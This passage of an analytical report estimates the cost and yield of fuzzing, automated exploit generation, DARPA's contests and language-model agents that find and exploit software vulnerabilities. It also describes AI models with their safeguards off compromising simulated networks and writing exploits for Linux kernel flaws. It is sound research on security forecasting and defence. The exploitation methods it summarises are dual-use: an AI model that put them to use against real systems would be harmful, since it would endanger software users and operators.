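Reports of all kinds averaged about 450 a month up to October 2020 and 960 a month from then to January 2025. But the number of projects roughly quadrupled over the second period, and the average number of reports per project fell from 76 to 60, even though the older projects had four more years to accumulate them. If the service had found nothing in the 316 original projects after 2020, an average of only about 55 reports per new project would have accounted for the whole increase. It is therefore impossible to tell from the totals alone whether the service kept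 finding bugs in all projects or only in new ones.

An average also doesn't show how much projects differ. *Fixing Security Vulnerabilities with AI in OSS-Fuzz* (2024) reports more than 400 bugs for FFmpeg but a mean of only 22 per project, calculated from a smaller count than the other studies use.

### What kinds of bugs are these?

Ding and Le Goues sorted their 23,907 reports by type of failure. About 52% were of six types that mainly make a program stop or hang, such as running out of time or memory. Another 23% pointed to faulty logic, such as an arithmetic overflow, which may or may not be dangerous. Reads of memory the program should not have accessed made up 14%. Writes past the end of a buffer, the most dangerous group, made up only 2%. In Google's totals for May 2025, about one find in five is a vulnerability.

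Almost none of the bugs OSS-Fuzz found became CVE records. Ding and Le Goues searched the CVE catalogue for references to OSS-Fuzz reports and found 98, or 0.4% of the bugs, though some records may lack the reference. Even if only a fifth of the reports were vulnerabilities, about 2% of those had a record. Kato and colleagues cite a survey of 57 research papers on fuzzing in which 635 of 1,600 confirmed vulnerabilities, or 40%, had CVE identifiers. Researchers get credit for a CVE, but for a maintainer who has just fixed the bug, it is mostly extra paperwork. OSS-Fuzz could have found twice as many bugs in those years without a visible change in the catalogue.

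Fuzzer reports are reliable, which matters when comparing them with the output of language models. Kilian and Ingram describe the false positive rate as near zero, because each report comes with an input that makes the program fail. However, Ding and Le Goues classed 13% of reports as flaky, meaning that the same input does not always reproduce the failure. Developers had left 86% of the flaky reports unfixed, compared with 12% of the others.

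### What happens after a project joins

Shirai and colleagues followed 878 projects through about 1.12 million fuzzing sessions, which are scheduled runs, usually one a day. For each session number, they calculated the share of projects in which OSS-Fuzz found at least one bug. The share was 36% in the first session and 20% in the second. It first fell below 5% at the 26th session. After that, it stayed close to a median of 2.19%, with a slight downward trend, for more than two thousand sessions.

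This is a surge followed by a decline, but the decline stops much earlier than it would for a program that wasn't changing. If neither the code nor the fuzzer had changed, and bugs were evenly spread on a logarithmic scale, the chance of a new bug would be inversely proportional to the number of sessions already run. It would fall from 4.9% at the 26th session to below 0.06% at the 2,263rd, the last one that Shirai and colleagues analysed. The typical rate was about forty times higher.

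Some of the difference may arise because only projects that joined early could reach two thousand sessions, and these may well be larger or more actively developed than the rest. Shirai and colleagues also excluded projects with fewer than 365 measurements of code coverage, so the curve does not describe projects that dropped out soon after joining.

Even so, the low rate after the surge produces many finds over time. At one session a day, a rate of 2.19% means a project's fuzzing finds at least one bug on about eight days a year. A project's first 25 sessions together include about two to five such days, if no later session has a higher rate than the second. Between 2020 and 2025, OSS-Fuzz averaged roughly 800 projects, and about 230 joined each year. On these figures, the established projects would have had some 6,400 bug-finding days a year, and the newcomers' first 25 sessions would have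 had between 400 and 1,200.

That comparison understates the initial surge in bugs, because an early session that finds many bugs counts as only one bug-finding day. OSS-Fuzz received about 11,500 reports a year in this period, so many sessions must have found more than one. But the comparison does show what the totals could not, that old projects were clearly still yielding bugs.

Fuzzers find bugs in a single project much less regularly than the average suggests. Ding and Le Goues plotted cumulative finds for every project with more than 200 bugs, and many of the curves have long flat stretches broken by sudden bursts. This is partly because ClusterFuzz gives more machines to harnesses that are currently reaching new code and fewer to those that have stalled, which makes the bursts steeper and the flat stretches flatter. A plot of bugs against calendar time therefore doesn't strictly show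 how many bugs a given amount of fuzzing finds.

### How much comes from newly written code?

Old projects most likely keep yielding bugs because their developers keep introducing new ones. Zhu and Böhme, cited by both Shirai and colleagues and Kato and colleagues, examined about 23,000 OSS-Fuzz bugs and found that 77% were regressions, bugs that appeared with a recent change to the code. If the same share applies to Ding and Le Goues's data, about 17 of the bugs OSS-Fuzz found in the average project were already there when the project joined, and about 58 were introduced later.

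The share may be somewhat too high. To date a bug, ClusterFuzz runs the failing input on older versions of the program until it finds one that does not fail. This identifies the change that exposed the bug, which may not be the change that created it, as Nogikh (2023) points out in *Syzbot* about the same procedure in the Linux kernel. For example, a ten-year-old flaw that could only be reached through an unused function would look new once someone added a call to that function.

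Görz and colleagues tested the idea differently, by dividing bugs by the amount of new code. They tracked 342 C and C++ projects from 2016 to 2024 and counted how many bugs OSS-Fuzz found per changed line after each update to a harness. There was an initial burst, and then the rate stayed surprisingly stable, even where nobody touched the harness again. The pattern amounts to a simple model:

bugs found = initial burst + r × lines changed

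where r is the project's rate of bugs per changed line. Once the burst is over, the yield depends mostly on how fast the developers work. A team that halved its programming would see about half as many new bugs, however many machines kept fuzzing the old code.

The burst of bug discoveries comes in the first days after a harness update, although on average these updates hardly change how much of the code the fuzzer reaches. Projects that update their harnesses more often also find more bugs per changed line. This is consistent with a harness update acting like a change of tool, but active maintainers may simply be better at both updating harnesses and finding bugs.

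Shirai and colleagues found a third sign in the coverage data. The number of lines reached was the same as before in 61% of sessions that found no bug. In sessions that found one, it was unchanged in 21% of cases, had risen in 52% and had fallen in 28%. A fall usually means that developers have added code the fuzzer does not yet reach, so bugs turn up when the program is changing, whether coverage rises or falls.

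It is less clear how quickly fuzzing catches new bugs. Ding and Le Goues report a median of five days from a bug's introduction to its discovery. But Keller and colleagues, in *What Happens When We Fuzz?* (2023), examined 44,102 OSS-Fuzz issues and found a median of 324 days from introduction to fix, with the fix itself taking only two. The two studies probably date a bug's introduction differently. Ding and Le Goues used the date that ClusterFuzz assigns, which marks when the input began to cause a failure, but a search of the project's history can trace the faulty lines much further back. On either measure, many of the bugs found each year are in code written within the previous year.

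A long period with few new bugs can also result from a broken build. In late 2022, part of the fuzzing build for curl, a program that transfers data over the internet, stopped working because a library it needed no longer compiled. Other parts still built, so the failure triggered no alert, and fuzzing was largely ineffective for about a year before curl's developers repaired the build in early 2024. Someone who saw only curl's bug count for 2023 might have concluded that fuzzing had found everything it could. Across the 342 projects that Görz and colleagues studied, 18% of the daily coverage reports were missing, mostly because of broken builds.

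### Syzbot and the Linux kernel

The kernel offers a different test because it is one very large program that Google has fuzzed continuously. The fuzzer, syzkaller, generates short programs made of system calls, the requests that ordinary software makes to the kernel. Since 2017, a service called syzbot has built each new kernel, run syzkaller on it and sent reports to the developers.

Vyukov (2019), in *syzbot update and open problems*, counted 2,281 bugs that syzbot had reported in two years, about three a day. Developers had fixed two thirds of them. Nogikh, Potapenko and colleagues (2024), in *Syzbot BoF (LPC'24)*, counted 944 reports from January to August 2023, or 3.9 a day, and 1,479 in the same months of 2024, or 6.1 a day.

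Reports of kernel bugs had not declined after seven years, and in 2024 they rose by 57%. That year, the team changed syzkaller to plan its tests centrally instead of on each virtual machine. The team also began resetting the machine to a saved state after every test, and within a month this method had found more than 60 bugs that no other instance had detected. Finally, it began fuzzing bcachefs, a file system that syzbot had not covered before, which produced 144 findings. Without the bcachefs findings, reports would still have risen by about 41%.

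Developers could not keep up with the bugs being reported. Fixes rose by only 11%, from 479 to 530, and 1,226 bugs were still open. A forecast of bugs fixed based on bugs found, or the reverse, would have been badly wrong in 2024.

The cumulative totals are harder to use than these yearly comparisons. In November 2023, Nogikh counted about 6,000 reports out of some 17,000 findings that syzbot had detected. *Syzbot BoF (2025)*, by Nogikh, Potapenko and colleagues, gives a total of more than 13,500 reports since 2017. Adding 7,500 in two years would have taken about ten reports a day, well above the rate for 2024, so the two totals probably cover different sets of kernels or mailing lists. The comparison in *KGym* (2024) also needs care. It contrasts more than 5,000 fixed syzkaller bugs with a much smaller number from the two decades before 2016, but the earlier number comes from the CVE catalogue,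 which lists only vulnerabilities.

New findings can nearly stop in individual areas of the kernel. BPF is the part that lets users run small checked programs inside the kernel, and syzbot sends its maintainers a monthly summary. syzbot (2026), *[syzbot] Monthly bpf report (Feb 2026)* lists two new issues in 31 days, compared with 318 that developers had already fixed. syzbot (2026), *[syzbot] Monthly bpf report (Jul 2026)* lists no new issues. Two months are a small sample, but together with bcachefs they suggest that the total stays high because new areas produce an initial surge of findings while older ones produce almost none. The Linux Plumbers Conference listing *Syzbot BoF* (2025) still cites hundreds of findings each quarter.

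About 75% of the crashes that syzkaller finds come from changes less than a year old, according to *SyzRisk* (2024), which is close to the share of regressions among OSS-Fuzz bugs. The other main source of syzkaller reports is new abilities. Vyukov's team added a detector for leaked memory that led to 82 reports in three months, and the first support for Rust kernel code led to eight.

In *SyzRetrospector*, Bursey, Amiri Sani and Qian (2024) found that syzbot took more than 405 days on average to find a bug. For 559 bugs, they worked out the earliest date on which syzbot could have found each one, given the system calls it knew about and the checks built into the kernel at the time. The bugs had been out of reach for 331 days on average, so more machines would not have helped during roughly four fifths of the delay. A few very old bugs raise these averages above the typical wait. In *syzbot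 ci*, Nogikh (2025) reports a median discovery time of 51 days, with a quarter of bugs taking more than 291.

### What does a bug cost in machine time?

Three sources give enough detail about machines to estimate how much computing fuzzers use. Nogikh reported in 2023 that syzbot fuzzed the Linux kernel on 150 to 200 virtual machines. *From Coverage to Causes* (Ganguly and Menzies, 2025) gives figures for two fuzzers that test JavaScript engines, the part of a browser that runs a web page's code. Fuzzilli found just over 17 bugs in six months on 500 processor cores, and DIE found 48 in a week on 388 to 839 cores. For OSS-Fuzz, the only computing figure is 25,000 machines, from Böhme and Falk.

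Converting these figures into money requires assuming that a core rents for five cents an hour, every machine ran all the time, each of syzbot's virtual machines had two cores, and each of Google's 25,000 machines had one. The syzbot estimate uses 175 machines and the 944 reports from the first eight months of 2023. The OSS-Fuzz estimate uses the average of about 5,400 reports a year up to October 2020.

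| Search | Bugs | Core-hours per bug | Machine cost per bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIE, one week | 48 | 1,400 to 2,900 | $70 to $150 |
| syzbot, January to August 2023 | 944 | 2,200 | $110 |
| OSS-Fuzz, average year to 2020 | 5,400 | at most 41,000 | at most $2,000 |
| Fuzzilli, six months | 17 | 129,000 | $6,400 |

The OSS-Fuzz figure is an upper limit because the 25,000 machines also fuzzed Chrome, and the calculation leaves out Chrome's bugs. It may be far too high, since Google probably ran fewer machines in the early years. If one in five OSS-Fuzz bugs is a vulnerability, the upper limit is about $10,000 per vulnerability. The other rows also include bugs of every kind, so their cost per vulnerability would also be higher than their cost per bug.

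All four estimates include the machine time that found nothing, but none includes labor, which may well cost more than the machines. Someone has to describe each kernel interface before syzbot can test it properly. If this and the rest of the upkeep took two engineers at $250,000 a year each, their pay would add about $350 to every report, three times the cost of the machines. That figure excludes the pay of the developers who read the reports and write the fixes.

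Fuzzilli's bugs cost 44 to 95 times as much as DIE's, although both tools searched the same kind of software. The length of the search probably explains part of the gap. DIE searched for only a week, while bugs were still cheap to find, whereas Fuzzilli's six months included a long stretch after they had become expensive.

Ganguly and Menzies ran standard fuzzers on V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome, for several weeks of processor time without a single crash. They take this as consistent with other work on falling yields in heavily tested software, but the run was too short to show that JavaScript engines are now almost free of bugs that a fuzzer can find. Four weeks on one core is only 672 core-hours. Even at the rate DIE achieved in its best-known week, a fuzzer would be expected to find only 0.25 to 0.5 bugs in that time, so a run without crashes would be unsurprising whether or not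 yields had fallen.

Syzbot's machine cost per report, by contrast, fell by about a third, to about $70, if it used as many machines in 2024 as in 2023. That is a large improvement for a fuzzer in its eighth year on the same program, and it came from changes to the method and the target. However, Nogikh and colleagues did not state how many machines syzbot used in 2024, so some of the extra reports may have come from extra machines.

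### The price of finding vulnerabilities sooner

In October 2026, Kato and colleagues simulated the effect of additional fuzzing. They took 968 vulnerabilities that OSS-Fuzz had found in 15 C and C++ projects, and trained a model to predict, for each day of a project's history, whether that day's changes had introduced one. The model flagged about two thirds of the days that had introduced a vulnerability, but only about 6% of the days it flagged had done so. A rule then assigned each flagged day a number of extra fuzzing sessions. If a vulnerability had originally taken 40 daily sessions to find, the simulation counted it as found when the rule assigned 40 or more, and counted all the assigned sessions as wasted when it assigned fewer.

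| Rule for assigning extra sessions | Extra sessions | Vulnerabilities found | Sessions per vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on lines changed | 11,084 | 121 | 92 |
| Median of past finds | 35,925 | 209 | 172 |
| Regression on all measurements | 18,861 | 107 | 176 |
| In proportion to lines changed | 38,334 | 213 | 180 |
| Random, within the middle half of past finds | 188,985 | 278 | 680 |

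The rule that used the fewest sessions did so because it stops early, and it found only an eighth of the vulnerabilities. The median rule took 24,841 more sessions and found 88 more vulnerabilities, or 282 sessions for each additional one. The random rule took another 153,060 sessions and found 69 more, or about 2,200 sessions each. The rules search in slightly different ways, so this is only roughly a yield curve, but the number of sessions needed to find another vulnerability rises about as steeply as in Böhme and Falk's experiments.

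The extra sessions provide only earlier discovery, since OSS-Fuzz eventually found all 968 vulnerabilities on its normal schedule. This makes their results different from the finds in the other table. Earlier discovery can still be worth paying for, because attackers can exploit a flaw until somebody fixes it. The simulation also assumes that forty sessions on one day achieve as much as one session a day for forty days. In reality the code would have changed during those forty days, and some of the later changes may have made the flaw reachable.

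The cost of a session is hard to estimate. Kato and colleagues define a session as one day's fuzzing of one project and note that the processor time it uses is not public. If a session lasts ten minutes on one core, a common default for fuzzing code changes, 92 sessions take about 15 hours and cost less than a dollar. If each session instead uses an equal share of 25,000 machines, divided among the 316 projects of 2020, 92 sessions cost about $8,700. The true cost for OSS-Fuzz surely lies between these two estimates, which differ by a factor of more than ten thousand.

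## What has automated exploitation achieved, and at what cost?

A fuzzer stops once it finds a crash, so the costs above don't include turning a flaw into a working exploit. Researchers have been trying to automate that step since the 2000s. Some of their costs look very low, down to $21 per exploit, but those figures come from collections of mostly small programs that few people had searched for flaws. There is also much less evidence than there is for fuzzers, because almost every experiment used a different kind of target.

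### An exploit as a solved equation

AEG (automatic exploit generation), a system from Carnegie Mellon University, takes a program's source code and tries to return a working exploit. Avgerinos, Cha and colleagues (2011), in *AEG*, define an exploit as an input x that meets two conditions at once:

bug(x) ∧ exploit(x) = true

AEG looks for an input that makes a program commit a memory error and then run code of the attacker's choosing. It uses symbolic execution to work out what an input must look like to reach the error, and runs the compiled program to learn how its memory is laid out. It then passes the conditions for reaching the error and for running the attacker's code to a constraint solver. If the solver finds no solution, AEG moves on to the next possible bug. Any solution is an exploit, which AEG then tests, so false alarms are very unlikely, unlike with a tool that only flags suspicious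 code.

Most of the difficulty lies in choosing which paths through the program to examine. AEG skips inputs that could not lead to an exploit, such as those too short to overflow any of the program's buffers. This restriction alone nearly tripled the number of exploitable bugs AEG found within 10,000 seconds.

AEG produced 16 exploits for 14 open-source programs, taking just under two minutes each on average. Two of the exploits used previously unreported flaws. The other 14 used flaws already in public advisories, where Avgerinos and colleagues had found the programs. Every program on their list yielded at least one exploit, so the list probably contains only the programs on which AEG worked, and we can't calculate a success rate from it.

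The system also needed a user to specify how the input should begin in five cases, and almost the whole input in a sixth. Only two of the exploits worked over a network, while the rest required the attacker to already have access to the machine. Avgerinos and colleagues did not try to defeat two common defences, one that randomises the memory layout and one that stops the processor from running data as code.

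A year later, the same group's *Unleashing MAYHEM on Binary Code* (Cha, Avgerinos and colleagues, 2012) described Mayhem, which no longer needed source code and worked on compiled programs like those that users install. It exploited 29 programs, 22 on Linux and 7 on Windows, and again two of the flaws were new. The fastest exploit took two seconds and the slowest almost four hours. All 29 together took about five hours on a desktop computer, which would cost around 25 cents at the price of five cents per core-hour used earlier.

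That figure excludes the work of developing Mayhem and any programs on which it failed. It also excludes much of the work of finding the bugs, because for ten of the 29 programs Cha and colleagues gave Mayhem an input that already caused a crash. To test how much Mayhem relied on such inputs, they gave it shorter and shorter pieces of them for six programs. In most cases there was a point where removing a single character could make Mayhem miss the bug.

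### What share of bugs can a machine exploit?

The group's searches of whole software collections are more useful for forecasting, because they include the failures. *Automatic Exploit Generation* describes a small one from 2012, in which the Carnegie Mellon researchers ran a very simple fuzzing script on 1,168 programs from Debian, a version of Linux. In 13 minutes it produced 756 crashes, which they traced to 52 bugs. They checked the bugs by hand and found that five were exploitable. Mayhem exploited four of the five, taking at most 28 seconds each.

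Mayhem failed on the fifth exploitable bug because a single condition overwhelmed the constraint solver. The condition was superfluous, and once the researchers had removed it by hand, Mayhem exploited the bug in less than five seconds. Without that help, Mayhem exploited 80% of the exploitable bugs but only 8% of all the bugs. A forecaster who multiplied a fuzzer's total bug count by 80% would overestimate the number of exploits tenfold.

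The group later searched nearly everything in Debian. *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* (Brumley, 2018) reports 13,875 new bugs in 37,391 programs. Of those bugs, 250 (1.8%) led to exploits that opened a command shell. Brumley puts the cost at 28 cents per bug and $21 per exploit.

These figures are approximate. At 28 cents each, 13,875 bugs cost about $3,900, or $16 for each of the 250 exploits, not $21. The prices probably date from an earlier stage of the project, when the counts were lower. Brumley also gives five minutes of processor time per program, but the stated total of three years works out to 42 minutes. Even so, errors of this size hardly matter in a comparison with syzbot, whose estimated $110 per kernel bug is about 400 times the 28-cent figure.

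The gap is so large mainly because the targets differed. Most of Debian's programs had probably been fuzzed far less than the kernel, which had undergone years of fuzzing, and Mayhem tested each one only briefly. It was finding the easy bugs that turn up early in testing, across thousands of programs, so we can infer little from the price about what the next 250 exploits would have cost.

Many of the exploits were also of little use to an attacker, because a person who tricks a program on their own computer into opening a command shell usually gains nothing they did not already have. Brumley compares Mayhem's $21 with the $145,000 that a hacker known as Loki won at a 2016 contest for three exploits, or about $48,000 each, but Loki broke into up-to-date versions of Chrome, Edge and Safari. In early 2013, according to *Automatic Exploit Generation*, the tools could typically exploit buffer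 overflows in programs the size of common Linux utilities, but not in large programs such as web browsers.

### The Cyber Grand Challenge

DARPA offered $2 million to the winner of a contest between systems built to find, exploit and patch flaws without human help. More than 100 teams registered. In the qualifying round in June 2015, each system had 24 hours with 131 insecure programs written for the contest. At this stage, a system only had to make a program crash, not exploit the flaw.

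The qualifying scores were a poor guide to how many flaws a system had found. The security company Trail of Bits reports in *How We Fared in the Cyber Grand Challenge* (2015) that its system found vulnerabilities in 65 of the programs but came ninth and failed to qualify. Shellphish, a team from the University of California at Santa Barbara, crashed only 42 and qualified. *Mechanical Phish* (Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues, 2018), Shellphish's own account, reports that one of the systems with the most crashes missed the final because its patches performed badly.

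Seven systems reached the final in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. They ran on DECREE, an operating system DARPA built for the contest. A tool that uses symbolic execution needs a model of what each system call does. Linux has more than 300 system calls and DECREE has seven, which spared the teams a great deal of tedious modelling. Their systems could not run on ordinary software without that additional modelling.

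The contest ran for 96 rounds over a little more than nine hours, according to the times in Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*. Systems earned points for exploits that worked against their opponents' copies of a program and for protecting their own copy without breaking it or slowing it down. DARPA also gave each system's patches to its rivals, which could study them for weaknesses or reuse them.

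The seven systems together proved vulnerabilities in 20 of 82 sets of programs, or 24%, according to a message from Chris Eagle included in Auto (2017), *DARPA CGC Recap*. In at least five of the 20, the systems found flaws the programs' authors had not intended. Most of the flaws were stack overflows, the same simple kind AEG had handled five years earlier. Eagle thought only one exploit had properly used corruption of the heap, the memory a program reserves as it runs, though every program managed its heap in a way the teams had never seen.

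DARPA gave each of the seven teams 1,280 processor cores. If every core ran throughout the final, the teams used about 82,500 core-hours, or 4,100 for each of the 20 successes. At five cents per core-hour, the computing cost roughly $200 per success. That is about twice syzbot's cost per report, but the successes were exploits instead of crashes, and the software was much simpler.

Labour cost far more. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues estimate that their system took about three person-years of work, which comes to $750,000 at the $250,000 a year assumed for syzbot's engineers. Their prize for finishing third was also $750,000.

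Mayhem, by then the product of a company Brumley had co-founded, won with 270,042 points. *Communications of the ACM* reports that the highest score was less than 11% above the lowest. The next day, Mayhem entered the annual contest for human hackers at the DEF CON conference and came last of 15 teams, with 63% of the winner's score. It was close behind the 14th team, and Brumley reports that it was ahead of some teams on two of the three days.

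### How little reached ordinary software

DARPA's programme manager, Mike Walker, did not expect the 2016 systems to be useful straight away. In the US Department of War's *DARPA: Autonomous Bug-Hunting Bots Will Lead to Improved Cybersecurity*, Walker compares them to Stanley, the car that won the agency's 2005 race for driverless vehicles but could not handle traffic. The systems used huge amounts of computing power on small example programs, and the bugs they found were simpler than real-world bugs. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues agreed that the systems would struggle with real software.

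Parts of the systems were useful, however. The contest made angr, Shellphish's toolkit for analysing compiled programs, much faster and more reliable, and other research groups and companies adopted it. ForAllSecure, the winning company, also tried its system, Mayhem, on real programs. Its *Applying Cyber Grand Challenge Technology To Real Software* reports finding more than ten bugs in about 60 hours on one workstation, in a library that others had already fuzzed. This is a good result, but it comes from the vendor and covers bugs, not exploits, in a single target.

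In the final, Mayhem found 67% of its bugs by fuzzing, often after symbolic execution had led the fuzzer to a promising part of the program, and the other 33% by symbolic execution. Combining the two methods also works on ordinary software, but exploiting the resulting crashes is much harder when the target is a browser with modern defences.

Heelan had worked on the equation-solving approach in 2009 and, in *Greybox Automatic Exploit Generation for Heap Overflows in Language Interpreters*, still considered it workable on poorly protected devices, such as cheap internet-connected gadgets. But applying it to something as large as a web browser remained an open problem. Heelan's later research therefore took a different approach and concentrated on one type of flaw in one type of program. This is real progress, but forecasters can't infer from such a narrow solution when machines will exploit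 software in general.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's second contest ran from 2023 to 2025 and used real open-source software. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC)*, analysed its final using the organisers' data and the teams' source code. Forty-two teams entered and seven reached the final in August 2025, where their systems ran without human help for about 143 hours. Each team had $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 for language models.

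The targets came from 24 code repositories, ranging from 16,000 lines for libexif, which reads the data attached to photographs, to 4.9 million for Wireshark. The organisers placed 63 vulnerabilities in them, 40 in C code and 23 in Java. They wrote most of these by hand, using old flaws as models, so that a language model could not simply remember the answer. A few were genuine flaws that had turned up while they prepared the contest or that OSS-Fuzz had found but nobody had reported. Eight of the 48 scored tasks contained no planted flaw, so the systems could score on them only by finding real ones.

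In 32 of the tasks, the systems had to examine a particular change to the code. The changes that contained planted flaws were at most 1,407 lines long, which greatly narrowed the search. In the other 16 tasks, the flaw could be anywhere in the repository. The organisers also supplied fuzzing harnesses for every scored task.

All seven teams ran fuzzers. When looking for flaws, two teams used language models only to improve the fuzzing, for instance by writing starting inputs. The other five also had models look for suspicious code and then write an input to trigger the flaw. Because the contest tested old and new tools in combination, we can't tell from its results how much of the yield came from the models.

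If all seven teams had spent their whole budgets, the final would have cost $945,000, or $15,000 per planted flaw. The cost per flaw found would be higher if the systems missed any. But the teams may have spent less, and the money also paid for writing patches and searching code that contained no planted flaws. The later test in which *FuzzingBrain V2* found 90% of 40 flaws from the final is easier to interpret.

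Lbath and colleagues class results on the planted flaws as benchmark evidence, separate from findings in software as released by its developers. This distinction seems right. The planted flaws were new, while those left in a real library have been missed by years of fuzzing and human review, so a system that finds 90% of planted flaws may find very few of the remaining real ones.

The technology moved into everyday use more easily this time because the teams had built it for ordinary software from the start. The Record's *AI Cyber Challenge winners at DEF CON 2025* (2025) reports that DARPA released four of the seven systems immediately and planned to release the others within weeks. *Look Here, Then Decide* (De Wachter, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have since made such systems run on local machines and extended the approach to OSS-Fuzz projects.

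### Why the two contests do not make a curve

It is tempting to draw a line from 24% in 2016 to 90% on the flaws of 2025. The two percentages measure very different things:

| | Cyber Grand Challenge, 2016 final | AI Cyber Challenge, 2025 final |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 82 sets of small programs written for the contest | 48 scored tasks from 24 real C and Java repositories |
| What the systems received | Compiled programs | Source code, build tools and fuzzing harnesses |
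| Proof of a flaw | An exploit that worked against rivals' copies | An input that made the program fail |
| Length | About 9 hours | About 143 hours |
| Resources per team | 1,280 processor cores | Up to $135,000 for computing and models |

The most important difference here is the proof each contest required. A system in the 2025 final could stop at the crash, as a fuzzer does, so that contest is evidence about discovery and repair rather than exploitation. It was an easier test of exploitation than the first contest, but a much harder test of finding flaws in large programs. These differences push the success rate in opposite directions, and nobody has measured the size of either effect.

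Like the percentages, the 2016 and 2025 scores are not comparable. In 2025, proof of a flaw earned up to 2 points and a patch up to 6, and both lost value as time passed. A team that found ten flaws and patched none would get at most 20 points for them, while a team that found and patched only three could get 24. The penalty for false reports was small by comparison. A team whose submissions were only 50% accurate lost 6% of its score on that task. In 2016, the points for each program depended heavily on keeping it running, and Mayhem won despite serious trouble keeping programs running halfway through the contest.

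A fairer comparison would run the 2025 systems on the 2016 programs and require exploits, or give a current agent both sets of tasks. Even then, a language model may have seen the 2016 programs and their flaws in training, since both have been public for years.

### Whole networks and stolen dollars

Exploitation tests have since moved even further from single programs. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has models attack simulated company networks, where an attacker must combine several weaknesses to get from one machine to the next. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models took over the institute's hardest network without human help in every run they completed. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

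Nobody had deliberately left a way into this network, and the models had to do original security research to get through it. But OpenAI's safeguards were off, no defenders were trying to stop the attack, and a set-up mistake gave the models more access at the start than the institute had intended. Without these advantages, a real attacker would probably pay more or get caught.

The $168 is close to the roughly $200 of computing that each success cost in 2016, but the similarity is a coincidence. The 2016 figure was for exploiting one small program on a toy operating system, while the $168, ten years later, was for taking control of a hardened network. Because the task became far harder, a curve of cost alone would miss almost all of the progress.

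Anthropic used another measure in a December 2025 study of smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain. It valued exploits by the dollars they could take. This lets one subtract the cost of the search and see whether an attack would be profitable. But one flaw in a contract holding $10 million counts as much as a thousand flaws in contracts holding $10,000 each. The yield would also double if the price of the cryptocurrency doubled, even if the models had not improved.

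### Is there a trend?

Measuring a trend requires repeating the same test at different times, and this record contains hardly any such repeats. Cha and colleagues did run Mayhem on some of the programs that AEG had exploited a year earlier. Mayhem took 3.4 times as long on average, but it was solving a harder problem because it had no source code, so the slower times don't show that the field had gone backwards.

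The repeated tests from 2026 do show rapid improvement, but only between a few models. Mythos Preview's large lead over Claude Opus 4.6 at exploiting Firefox comes from a single experiment. On the institute's hardest network, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded and the two newer models always did. That is clear improvement, but it is little help in estimating the rate, because the newer models might have barely managed the task or might have been able to manage one ten times harder. The rate is easier to estimate from indexes that combine many exploit benchmarks, or from measurements of how long a task a model can complete.

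The results from 2011 to 2026 cover enough years to show a trend, but they are not comparable enough to do so, and a forecaster should treat them as separate points. Mayhem produced working exploits in Debian for $21 each, but for years afterwards the same methods could not handle a web browser. Low prices on easy targets are weak evidence that hard ones will soon be cheap to exploit, so a forecast of exploitation has to start from results on the kind of software it covers.

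## What have language-model agents found, and at what cost?

Language-model agents began reporting new vulnerabilities in real software in 2024. By November 2026, Anthropic alone had sent outside maintainers more than 5,000 reports, and a single OpenAI search had found 948 serious flaws in the Linux kernel. Companies usually publish how many flaws they reported and sometimes how many proved real, but rarely what the search cost. The few usable figures range from about $300 to $1,900 per finding, excluding the cost of human checking.

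### The record from 2024 to late 2026

Google's agent Big Sleep was reporting zero-days by late 2024. Lbath and colleagues count 87 reports on its public tracker by October 2026, and maintainers had fixed 82 of them. The fix rate is high, but the total is small, fewer than the number of vulnerabilities OSS-Fuzz was finding in an average month.

At this stage, a skilled person with a good model could do about as well as an agent. *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability* (Heelan, May 2025) describes finding a flaw in ksmbd, the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. Heelan used OpenAI's o3 through its ordinary programming interface, without tools. But De Wachter and colleagues put the ratio of true to false findings in that experiment at about 1 to 50. Heelan had also already been auditing ksmbd and had found other bugs there, so an expert had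 chosen a promising place to look.

By June 2025, XBOW's agent had submitted 1,060 reports on HackerOne, a platform where companies invite outsiders to report flaws in their products. The companies had closed 886 of the reports and judged about 638 of those (72%) genuine. If every report still open were wrong, the share would drop to 60%. XBOW's staff reviewed the reports before submitting them, so the agent's own precision was probably lower. A genuine report can also describe a flaw that somebody else has already reported, so at most about 638 of the closed reports were new finds.

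Anthropic searched the Firefox browser for bugs with Claude Opus 4.6 and then with Mythos Preview, so Firefox should help show how much a better model matters. All 112 bugs that Opus 4.6 reported were real. After Mythos Preview arrived, Google's Chrome team, Microsoft and Firefox's maker, Mozilla, all shipped many times more security fixes than before, according to Lbath and colleagues. But the number of fixes also depends on how much a company spends on searching and how many engineers it assigns to repairs. Unless both stayed the same, we can't attribute the whole increase to the model.

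In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, and reported that the model had found thousands of high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities. It said many were ten or twenty years old and the oldest, in OpenBSD, was 27. By May, independent firms had assessed 1,752 of the model's findings and confirmed 90.6%, or about 1,587. The rate for the remaining findings could be lower if the firms received the most convincing ones first.

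Anthropic's disclosure dashboard shows that by 2 November 2026 the company had sent maintainers 1,871 reports that an outside firm had reviewed first, and maintainers had fixed 464 of them (25%). Including the 3,216 reports that Anthropic sent directly, maintainers had fixed 629 of 5,087 (12%). Most of the findings that the firms assessed were real, so the low share of fixes is probably due more to maintainers' limited time than to the model's mistakes. A forecaster who used that share to measure the model's precision would greatly underestimate it.

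OpenAI has a similar programme, Patch the Planet, whose first participants included curl, Go and Python. According to OpenAI's *patch the planet*, security researchers validate the findings, write or refine the patches and coordinate disclosure with each project. By November 2026 the programme had made 2,118 reports, and maintainers had fixed 506 of them.

OpenAI also ran the largest single search so far. Its *A thousand fewer paths to root* (4 November 2026) describes one run in which a cybersecurity model validated and wrote patches for 948 local privilege-escalation vulnerabilities in Linux. Such a flaw lets someone with an ordinary account take full control of the computer. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, adds that the model is unreleased and that the agents built a working exploit for every flaw.

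The table sets out these results in the form used for fuzzers. It counts a fix as confirmation that a report was real.

| Programme | Target | Effort | Reports | Confirmed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XBOW, to June 2025 | Companies on HackerOne | – | 886 closed | about 638 | 72% |
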